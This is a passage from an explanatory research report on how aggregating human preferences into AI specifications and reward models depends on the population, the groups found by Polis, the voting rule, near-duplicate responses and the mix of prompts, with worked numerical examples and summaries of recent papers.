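OpenAI's automated procedure, which resembles the Kemeny rule, also worked with four options. But to exploit the problem, a participant would need to know how everyone else will answer. People in an online survey don't know this, though a campaign group with good polling could predict it better. The problem is unfair even if nobody exploits it, because by answering, some people may have moved the result away from what they wanted.

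For up to eleven people and four options, Brandt, Geist and Peters found a majority-based rule that satisfies participation. It exists only as a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of head-to-head results. It agrees with maximin in 99.8% of them, but a developer would struggle to explain the other 0.2% to the public.

### Adding groups to a consensus score

Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus for the American constitution, which multiplies together the agreement rates of the different groups. Because this measure counts groups rather than people, it responds to newcomers quite differently from a voting rule.

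Suppose Polis has found groups A and B, and a third group, C, then joins. Participants have voted on whether the AI should be brief and whether it should be formal:

| The AI should be | A agrees | B agrees | C agrees | Score without C | Score with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Formal | 95% | 60% | 90% | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Brevity leads until C joins, and then formality leads. Whether C makes up 2% of participants or half of them makes no difference, apart from the small correction that Polis applies to statements with few votes.

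The order can also change when nobody joins. Suppose Polis divides A into two halves with identical views. Brevity now scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and formality 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.54. Formality wins because the rule counts A's opinion twice. Splitting B instead would put brevity further ahead, at 0.51 to 0.34.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores statements by the lowest rate of agreement in any group. Such splits don't change this score, since a copy of a group has the same rate as the original. Brevity stays ahead by 80% to 60% whichever group Polis divides. But the order still reverses when C joins, with Brevity at 50% and the other statement at 60%. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) avoids depending on particular groups by giving guarantees to every subset of participants.

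Whether group-aware consensus satisfies reinforcement depends on how the developer merges the publics. If each country's groups remain separate, a statement's merged score is its score in one country times its score in the other, so a statement that comes first in both countries also comes first overall. The rule combines groups' scores with equal weight, much as the Borda score combines people's rankings.

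Polis may instead sort people from both countries into the same two groups, A and B, and then reinforcement can fail. Suppose that in each country 70% of both groups want the AI to be brief, which gives a score of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the first country 95% of A and 50% of B want it to be formal, and in the second 50% of A and 95% of B do. Formality scores 0.475 in each country, so both put brevity first. If the countries are the same size, 72.5% of each merged group want formality, which now scores 0.53 and wins. The score is meant to protect minorities, but merging the countries hides the fact that half of one group in each did not agree with formality.

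A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as groups join. The American cut-off of 0.723 required about 85% agreement in each of two equally supportive groups. With three groups it would require about 90%, and with five about 94%. Repeating the whole procedure, including the count of ideas, would change the cut-off, but reusing 0.723 would produce a shorter constitution from a public with more groups.

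### Whether Polis finds the same groups again

All these calculations take the groups as given, but Polis recalculates the groups as people join. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* measured how much the groups depend on the order of events, but did not test what happens when a new public joins a finished conversation.

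The study recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from their final votes, without the earlier results that Polis normally starts from. It got the same number in 70 conversations, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in 9. The new numbers are not necessarily better, but in more than a third of the conversations, the number of groups depended on the earlier results as well as the final votes. This affects the consensus score, which Polis calculates by multiplying together one factor for each group. If Indian participants joined an American conversation, the result could therefore differ from the result if both publics had voted from the start.

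Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that the best number of groups can switch briefly, especially early on, when each vote has more effect. Polis therefore adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row. This filters out brief switches, but a lasting change in who votes would still affect the number of groups, as it should. The limit of five groups matters more for a global survey, since six publics with distinct views could not each have their own group.

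The order in which groups join also affects the statements. Suppose Indian participants submit new statements after the Americans have finished voting. No American has voted on these, so when Polis calculates the opinion groups, it fills in the missing votes with the average of the Indian votes. If the groups follow nationality, the consensus formula sets American agreement at one half, its value for a group with no votes. A new statement then can't score above 0.5, even if every Indian participant agrees with it, and 0.5 is well below the American cut-off.

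Newcomers may also never see what the first public rejected. Polis normally gives priority to statements that earlier voters agreed with. According to *It Takes Three to Converse*, after ten votes a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed, other things being equal. (A bug disabled this between March 2025 and July 2026.) If the first ten Americans opposed a statement, few Indian participants would get to vote on it, even if they would have supported it.

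A developer can avoid most of this by showing both publics the same statements and calculating the groups once, after all the votes are in. *It Takes Three to Converse* recommends that organisers analyse the complete data themselves in any case. Repeating the calculation with two, three, four and five groups would show which statements are included only because of how voters were grouped.

### Clean merges or majority favourites

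With three or more options, no rule for picking a single winner can guarantee both that an option chosen by two separate groups still wins when they merge, and that an option a majority prefers to each alternative wins. Scoring rules guarantee the first and majority-based rules the second. Randomized rules such as maximal lotteries can soften the conflict, but they don't help a developer who wants one fixed answer in a written specification.

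If the developer plans to add countries one at a time and publish each result, the case for a scoring rule is fairly strong. Two countries that had each chosen an overview would have good reason to distrust a procedure that produced a refusal when their votes were combined. *Optimal Voting* also uses Young's theorem to show that, under the paper's assumptions, some scoring rule gives the highest expected welfare.

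With a single pooled survey, nobody sees separate national results, so a failure of reinforcement would go unnoticed, but people would notice if a majority favourite were rejected. In the group of eleven, the six people who prefer R to N could look at the published answers and ask why they lost to five. The developer could correctly reply that N has more first places and fewer last places than R, but the six may not find that persuasive.

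## What goes wrong when a reward model's raters differ from its users?

Most developers pay raters to choose between two responses at a time rather than running a vote on people's full rankings. They train a reward model on these choices, then train the assistant to write responses that score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services researchers have used to find raters. Developers don't have to pick an aggregation rule, but the training follows one anyway, and that rule may give a different answer for the raters than for the users.

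### How comparisons become scores

A reward model gives every response y a score r(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. For every comparison in which a rater chose y over z, training adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

and looks for the scores with the lowest total. The loss is 0.13 if y leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training pushes the chosen responses up and the rejected ones down.

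Taken literally, the model assumes that one set of scores fits everybody, and that a rater who disagrees has made a mistake. To see what it does when raters simply want different things, suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that training can set each response's score freely. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. If we raise r(y) slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to the average of

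σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

over all the responses z that raters compare with y. At the lowest loss, this average is zero for every response, so the average of P(y, z) equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The first of these is the Borda score of y, expressed as an average rather than in points. The second rises with r(y), and it is the same function of the score for every response, if we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in 1929.

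### A ten-point gap between raters and users

Suppose raters and users rank the same three responses as before: the refusal (R), the overview (N) and the opinion (O). 70% of raters hold the ranking RNO and 30% hold NOR, while 60% of users hold RNO and 40% hold NOR. Raters compare each pair of responses equally often.

| | Raters | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda score of R | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Borda score of N | 1.3 | 1.4 |
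| Borda score of O | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share who prefer R to N | 70% | 60% |
| Share predicted by a model trained on this group | 54% | 42% |

A reward model trained on the raters ranks R first, but one trained on the users would rank N first, although a majority of users prefer R. If a share p of people hold RNO, R gets 2p points and N gets 2 − p, so R ranks first only when p is above two thirds. The raters and users hold the same two rankings, in proportions that differ by only ten percentage points.

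The last row of the table shows how poorly the scores fit. No set of scores can match all three pairwise shares, because everyone prefers N to O but many people prefer O (the overview) to R (the refusal). Training instead produces scores with the right averages, and for the users, those scores predict that most people prefer O to R. A developer can look for this problem by comparing a model's predictions with the actual shares for each pair.

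The next stage of training enlarges small differences in score. A penalty keeps the assistant close to how it behaved before. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and the developer chooses k. Suppose k is 10 and the assistant used to give refusals and overviews equally often. It would refuse about five times as often as it gives an overview if trained on the raters' scores, but give an overview about 21 times as often as it refuses if trained on the users' scores.

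### Reducing the labels to a majority vote

Developers often ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the aggregation rule to Copeland's, which scores options by their head-to-head wins. R beats both other options among the raters and also among the users, so it stays first until the share with the ranking RNO falls to half.

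This holds only if enough people judge each pair. With one rater per pair, taking the majority changes nothing. With three independent raters, the majority picks R over N about 78% of the time among the raters and 65% among the users. The assistant then switches to R when 61% of people prefer it, instead of two thirds, so the users, at 60%, would still get N. With five raters per pair, the threshold falls to 59% and the users get R. The number of labels the budget allows per pair can therefore determine how the assistant handles a political question.

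Majority labels also don't record the size of the majority, so a preference held by 51% has the same effect as one held by 99%. In the earlier population with a Condorcet cycle, each of the three options wins one contest and loses one. All three get the same score, so the raters' labels don't change how the assistant answers.

### How a model can reverse a preference that everyone shares

If every rater prefers one response to another, the Borda score ranks the two correctly, and so does a Bradley–Terry model that fits a separate score for each response. A real reward model can't fit separate scores because it has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes each score from features of the text, using the same weights for every response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank two responses in the wrong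 order even when every rater agrees on which is better. The theorem covers models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide class of similar losses.

Their construction is easy to follow if we call the two features detail and warmth and measure both relative to a short answer:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
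| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of the short answer | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose 60% of raters value detail and warmth equally, and the other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. The first group ranks the first three answers long, medium, short, and the second group ranks them in reverse. The raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.27 for detail and zero for warmth.

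Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the weights, because the copies mostly repeat comparisons that the model has already balanced. Everyone prefers the copy of the short answer to the original. The second group likes that it has less detail, and for the first group the extra warmth more than makes up for the lost detail. But the model gives the copy a lower score, because it has a positive weight on detail and almost none on warmth.

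If the groups swap sizes, the weight on detail becomes negative and the model ranks this pair correctly. So whether the model matches a preference that everyone shares depends on how many raters take each side of a different question. A developer who has checked a reward model for such errors would have to check again after retraining it on new raters, even if they agree with the old ones about the pairs in question.

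*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the reward model's weights. Training can lower the loss on a comparison by widening the gap in scores, and wide gaps need large weights. If all raters agreed about everything, training could keep increasing the weights until every pair was in the right order. When raters disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction raises the loss on some of their comparisons, and this limits the weights. Training then puts most of the limited weight on differences that are large or come up often. A small difference that appears in one comparison gets very little, even if nobody disputes it.

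They show that a fixed budget for the total size of the model's weights can cause the error on its own, even with a single rater. Suppose the rater values warmth five times as much as detail. Answer A has one more unit of detail than B, and C has 0.1 more warmth and 0.1 less detail than B, so he ranks them A, C, B. Training puts nearly all of the budget on detail, because detail explains why he prefers A to both B and C. The model then wrongly ranks C below B, because C has less detail.

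Making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it will respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the weights. The polynomial example needs only three raters, but the number of responses grows with the degree, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten. A flexible model can therefore avoid the error on a small set of responses and make it on a larger one. Using majority labels does not guarantee unanimity either, since Ge and colleagues prove that a linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must violate it for some population.

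These are worst-case constructions, so they don't show how often commercial reward models make such errors. The linear model also keeps the features fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. Large groups of raters also rarely agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy instead have in mind a case where a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace the raters. Unanimity is common in that case, and a model that prefers the less helpful and less honest of two responses has plainly failed.

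The choice of comparisons matters as much as the model. Hollender and Kraiczy study an idealised setting where differences between responses are equally large and point equally often in every direction. They show that, under suitable assumptions, linear models in this setting satisfy unanimity, meaning they rank one response above another when every rater prefers it. The models can still violate majority consistency by contradicting a ranking that majorities support on every pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the training algorithm instead, and reports fewer violations of both properties than the linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

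### How much satisfaction training can lose

Even when the raters are a random sample of the users, training may leave users much less satisfied than they could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that training achieves, in the worst case. Like Alipour and Goyal, they assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, where β measures how consistently users choose.

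If someone faced with a perfect response and a worthless one picks the worthless one 1% of the time, β is log(99), or about 4.6. When each user gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. For ordinary reward models, with no penalty for changing the assistant, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

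| How often people pick a worthless response over a perfect one | β | No method can guarantee less than | Reward model, upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

Alipour and Goyal's bound for the Borda score is tighter in the last two rows, at 4.7 and 6.9. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on the pairwise preferences without scores, achieves the lowest possible distortion. When β is large, a reward model's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice that minimum.

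Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with ten responses and β = 4.6 shows. About 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. The special response gives average satisfaction of about 0.10, compared with 0.045 for any other. But when people compare it with another response, the 10.5% choose it almost every time, everyone else chooses the other response slightly more than half the time, and these effects cancel. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so no number of such comparisons can reveal which response is special.

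All figures in the table assume that researchers draw the two responses in each comparison independently from one pool, and that the assistant can adopt whichever response scores highest. In practice, the penalty for changing the assistant restricts this choice. Gölz and colleagues show that a reward model's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Suppose that β is 4.6 and that 96% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Raters see C about 200 times as often as A or B, perhaps because the developer took the comparisons from another company's model. The scores for A and B therefore depend almost entirely on comparisons with C, which they nearly always lose. B wins 4.9% of the time, mostly because the 4% prefer it, and A wins 4.6%, so B gets the higher score. This does no harm if the assistant can learn to write C.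 But if it almost never wrote C before, the penalty stops it from doing so now, and training moves it from A to B, which lowers average satisfaction from about 0.21 to 0.04. With β = 10 and a much smaller minority, the same construction lowers average satisfaction by a factor of about 600.

If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, a reward model's distortion has no limit for any β. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models to users more often than others.

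*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies reward-model training that clips extreme rewards. It attributes the exponential distortion found by Gölz and colleagues to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the assistant would have written before training. If the two sets of responses have the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. In a representative case where the distributions differ, distortion also grows with the logarithm of how far apart they are. This makes the result of Gölz and colleagues a warning against reusing comparisons collected on another model's responses, and a much weaker objection to reward models in general.

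Both analyses measure satisfaction in the same population that supplied the comparisons, so neither covers raters who differ from the users. If the populations differ, no bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions, because every rater could assign a value of 1 to a response that every user values at 0.

### What one comparison per person hides

A developer who learns that the users have changed might hope to recompute the result from the old comparisons. This is often impossible if each rater judged only one pair. Consider three populations:

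| Population | R over N | N over O | R over O | Prefer both R to N and N to O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half RNO, half ONR | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half NOR, half RON | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All six rankings equally | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

With one comparison per person, the developer sees only the three shares in the middle, which are the same for both populations. Everyone in the first population ranks the overview second, while everyone in the second ranks it first or last. Suppose the first-named half of each population grows to 70%. The first population then chooses R and the second chooses N, under both the Borda score and majority rule. The developer can't tell from the old comparisons which result to expect.

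The developer can fill in the last column of the table by asking each person for a second comparison. Anyone who prefers R to N and N to O must have the ranking RNO, so the share of people who give both answers is the share with that ranking. If different people judge different pairs, the developer can work out the shares of all six rankings, as long as everyone answers honestly and consistently.

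With four responses, the trick no longer works by itself, because the 24 possible rankings require 23 independent numbers and two comparisons per person supply at most 21. Halpern and colleagues describe two results that avoid this problem by assuming that people value responses by a weighted sum of features. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of types in the population, but one is not. One result assumes that people answer with Bradley–Terry noise, and the other assumes that they always choose the response they prefer. In a related model, asking people for the best of three responses is also enough under suitable conditions.

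The extra answers help only if the developer keeps track of who gave them. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up comparisons one at a time, so it treats two answers each from 500 people the same as one answer each from 1,000. For the same reason, Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion still applies to reward models when people give several comparisons. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses per prompt, so each person's ranking gives six linked comparisons, but standard training would discard the links.

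After recovering the types, the developer still has to find out how common each one is among the users.

### Recording which group each rater belongs to

Group labels can be more useful than extra comparisons from each rater. If the developer records each rater's country, for example, one comparison per person is enough to estimate how each country divides on every pair of responses. The developer can then estimate how a new population would divide by averaging the countries' results, weighted by each country's share of that population. This works only if views within each country stay the same and the raters represent their countries well.

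*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the assistant respond differently to different groups. Its algorithm uses one comparison per user and known group memberships, which may overlap. With enough data, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved to be the best possible for a whole population. For groups that don't overlap, the guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes, because it depends only on the preferences within each group.

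Smaller groups require more data. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 2% of the users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one with 20%. The assistant also needs access to a user's group memberships when it answers, so the method suits a service with accounts better than it suits a single written specification.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent for training and used held-out ratings to measure satisfaction. For the worst-off group, the best fixed choice would have been 8% better on average than what the algorithm provided, and 28% better than what Nash learning without groups provided. This is encouraging for small groups that a pooled result would neglect. But every group supplied training data, and people may divide differently over coffee than over how an AI should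 behave. To measure how much a mismatch between raters and users lowers satisfaction, a researcher would have to leave a group out of the training and then test the result on its members.

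## How much does the result depend on the questions and answers shown?

Even if a developer recruits raters who match the users exactly, those raters judge only the prompts and responses the developer shows them. The assistant will later receive other prompts and write other responses, so the resulting specification can suit the users badly even though nobody has joined, left or changed their mind.

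### A second copy of an answer

Of the raters from the last section, 70% rank the answers RNO (refusal, overview, opinion) and 30% rank them NOR. The Borda score puts R first. The developer then adds O′, which gives the same opinion as O in slightly clumsier words. Everyone ranks it just below O, so the rankings become RNOO′ and NOO′R, and a first place is now worth three points.

| Borda points per person | R | N | O | O′ |
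| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the copy | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | – |
| With the copy | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The overview now wins, although everyone still ranks R, N and O as before. The copy adds a full point to N, because everyone prefers the overview to an opinion, but only 0.7 to R, because 30% would rather have any opinion than a refusal. The share of people who must rank the options RNO for R to win rises from two thirds to three quarters with one copy of O, and to nine tenths with seven copies.

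Here the Borda score again violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority rule avoids this problem here because R beats every other option by 70 to 30 however many copies there are. Plurality rule has the opposite problem, because similar answers split their supporters. If the developer offers three equally popular wordings of the refusal, each is the favourite of about 23%, and the overview wins with 30%.

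Reward models inherit the Borda score's sensitivity to copies, and their training data contains many copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, with the responses in each cluster differing mainly in phrasing, order or length. Developers can often find and merge exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are harder. The model that writes the responses largely determines how many versions of each answer the raters see. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from that model, R scores higher than N only while opinions make up less than 40% of its responses. Above that share, training on the same raters' comparisons would produce an assistant that gives overviews.

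Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this effect in a training method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences without cycles for which the choice of responses to sample can put the majority's best response in any place except last. Sampling can't change the order if, whenever R beats N and N beats O, R beats O by at least as large a majority as in either of those comparisons. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition. The raters in the example don't, because everyone prefers N to O but only 70% prefer R to O.

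Developers also collect new comparisons on responses from the assistant they have just trained, so the result of one round affects what raters see in the next. Chen and colleagues prove that, with some training settings, this loop can swing back and forth indefinitely if the majorities form a cycle, or collapse onto a few extreme responses if the majorities grow along the ranking. They also identify settings that keep the loop stable.

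### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a training method as robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response has little effect on the scores. Specifically, for every tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two scores within δ of each other and moves no existing response's score by more than δ. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test, even when the comparisons exactly match the population's true preference shares.

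Their alternative treats each response as a point in a space S of possible responses. For text, the position can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. The weight w(y) of a response is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

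where P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, the first sum covers all pairs, and λ is a positive number that keeps the scores from growing without limit.

A near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. In one illustration, S is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at three of its corners with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added 0.1 away from the third, it gets a weight of 0.395, and the third's weight drops from 0.375 to 0.025. The other two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

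In the voting-age example, suppose R, N and O each have a weight of one third, and O′, the copy of O, takes half of O's share when it is added. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, R's weighted average chance of being preferred is 0.63 and N's is 0.60, with or without the copy. The weighted loss ranks responses by this average, so R, the refusal, stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest scores to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, it gave the highest scores to those about art. With the weighted loss, the average score for each topic stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose this case to show the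 problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. Each response appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair.

The guarantee depends on a good measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer still has to choose the embedding, the distance and the space S. The proof also assumes that people's preferences change little when a response changes little. This assumption can fail when two opinions on the voting age differ by a single "not", because they may be close together in an embedding even though the public is bitterly divided over them. And because the weights depend only on position, a bizarre response far from all the others gets a large weight even if no assistant would write it.

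### Copies that only some people treat as copies

In voting theory, two options are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A few voting rules are immune to clones, including instant-runoff voting (single transferable vote with one winner). In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) examines what happens when a small share of voters rank another option between the two. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting and the two other immune rules he studies all lose their immunity, however small that share is. With three options, a weaker form of immunity can survive. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries, random choices that no other random choice beats by majority on average, are also unaffected by exact copies but can be affected by near-copies.

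Results from real votes look better than the worst case. Delemazure examined local elections in Scotland, deliberations by small juries, and figure skating judges' rankings. The closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under rules immune to perfect clones.

Whether two responses are clones also depends on the population. Suppose everyone in the source population ranks a curt refusal right next to a refusal that links to official information. New users who rely on such links might rank the overview between the two. A developer who had dropped the refusal with the link as a duplicate would have removed the answer these users liked best.

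### When the mix of topics decides

Developers also choose the prompts. A policy here is an assistant's way of responding to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues define the preference for one policy over another as the chance that a random person prefers the first policy's response to a random prompt, which makes it an average over prompts.

Suppose a developer has to choose between a direct assistant, which recommends one course of action, and a reserved one, which lays out the options. On technical questions 80% of people prefer the direct assistant, and on personal questions 35% do. If t is the share of prompts that are technical, average support for the direct assistant is

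0.80t + 0.35(1 − t) = 0.35 + 0.45t

and it wins if t is above one third. With equal numbers of technical and personal prompts it gets 57.5%. If only a fifth are technical, it gets 44% and loses. The share of Indian users asking for technical help has fallen, as Khandelwal reported, so a shift of this kind is realistic. A developer who tuned the assistant on the earlier mix would have the wrong policy for the later one, even with the same users and the same opinions.

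In this calculation, topics play the same role as groups of voters, so a set of prompts can cause many of the same problems as a population. Suppose a third of prompts are about politics, a third about health and a third about programming, and everyone ranks the possible policies RNO for politics, NOR for health and ORN for programming. Even though everyone agrees on every topic, if one policy has to cover all three, R beats N on two thirds of prompts, N beats O on two thirds, and O beats R on two thirds.

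An assistant that refuses to answer questions about politics, gives overviews on health and opinions on programming avoids the conflict, and it stays best whatever the mix. A reward model can learn this pattern if it is flexible enough and its data covers every topic. A written principle that tells the assistant to be direct produces the pattern only if somebody writes in the exceptions.

The mix of prompts also affects measurements. The 80% agreement between OpenAI's participants and the Model Spec Ranker was measured on prompts chosen to be debatable, and the figure for everyday prompts could be quite different.

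### From judgments on cases to general principles

A specification has to cover cases that nobody judged, and the same judgments usually fit several principles. Suppose participants favour an overview when a user asks whether the voting age should fall. An editor could turn this into a rule to give overviews on political questions, or whenever informed people disagree. Only the second rule could call for an overview when someone asks which of two treatments for back pain is better. Applying either rule requires deciding what counts as political or who counts as informed, and the answer may vary between countries.

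Rewording statements as instructions adds further choices. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 185 statements, including some from the American vote on Polis, into instructions for choosing between two responses. They checked the instructions by hand and left 88.5% unchanged. At that rate, a constitution of 75 principles would need about nine corrections. One faulty instruction was to choose the response that seems like a friend, when the intended meaning was that the assistant should seem like one.

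They then had a model apply each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen a response. Positively framed principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's choices more closely than negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. But models they trained on a constitution followed the negative principles better. So the framing that best predicts what people want may not be the one a trained model follows best, and participants usually vote before anyone has decided which framing to use.

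Merging and pruning can also remove principles the public cared about. Kyrychenko and colleagues cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 with a statistical method that groups related principles, and the trained model still did well on tests of safety, reasoning and mathematics. The method doesn't need data on human preferences, which makes it less expensive but also means a developer could prune a public's constitution without consulting the public. People may still want a principle that doesn't improve a model's safety score.

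One safeguard is to go back to people with the finished text. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two whole constitutions and 50 others a selection of single principles. It asked participants what they personally wanted and what would suit the US population. It makes sense to ask about principles and whole constitutions separately, because someone can agree with every principle and still dislike how they combine.

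People can also write principles while considering specific cases. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), students in two classes drafted policies by discussing concrete cases, and their votes on the results showed more consensus than votes on policies from a baseline system. Participants also found it easier to understand one another's perspectives. But the voters had taken part in the process, so the study doesn't show whether outsiders would read the policies the same way.

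### Wording, language and seed statements

Support for a fixed text can depend on what people do just before they are asked about it. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants said whether they supported a policy for AI assistants, rated its clauses one by one, and then answered the original question again. Support rose every time. Participants may have understood the policy better by then, which would make the later answer more informed. But most users of the assistant will never go through the clauses, so the earlier answer may be closer to what they would say.

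Some answers may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or chose differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, but it's hard to say which verdicts were right. Removing raters also changes the source population, and those who remain may hold different values as well as steadier ones.

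The evidence on seed statements is weaker. According to *It Takes Three to Converse*, the organiser's opening statements, or seeds, set the tone of a Polis conversation. But the study analyses past conversations, so it can't show whether different seeds would have led to a different consensus. An organiser could test this by splitting one sample at random and giving each half different seeds. The choice could matter a good deal, since only about one in ten people add a statement, according to the forum guide *polis why and how to use it*. The guide recommends 10 to 15 seeds because they strongly affect early participation.

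Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that a public has a collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. They see the results as a compass for the public and warn against treating them as binding. They don't consider the results arbitrary, because a good procedure still responds to real changes in what people want. If they are right, "the answer the target population would have given" is incomplete until someone specifies the prompts, responses and wording. Context also matters for policy questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation in seven countries, found that the strength of people's preferences varied by sector as well as by country.

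A developer who wants to compare two populations should therefore show both the same material. Even then, raters may interpret the same words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Translation can also change the meaning, and requiring English, as OpenAI did, avoids this but excludes people who don't read it. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest statistical tests for items that work differently in different groups, or asking raters how they understood the criteria.

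## What have tests on more than one population found?

Most tests so far have used invented populations, because invented numbers make it easy to see how a rule fails. Tests on real people can show whether two populations disagree, whether a result from one population suits another, and whether the same people give the same answers when asked again.

How much two countries disagree doesn't determine whether a rule chosen in one will suit the majority in the other. If 80% of people in one country and 55% in another prefer the balanced overview to a refusal, a rule that gives overviews suits the majority in both, despite the 25-point gap. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the same rule goes against the majority in the second country, even though the gap is only 4 points.

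### Choosing a model on other people's behalf

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of raters affects people who have no say. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, from a platform for paid research participants. Most participants talked to language models about topics they chose, typically in six conversations. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The samples from the United States and the United Kingdom roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

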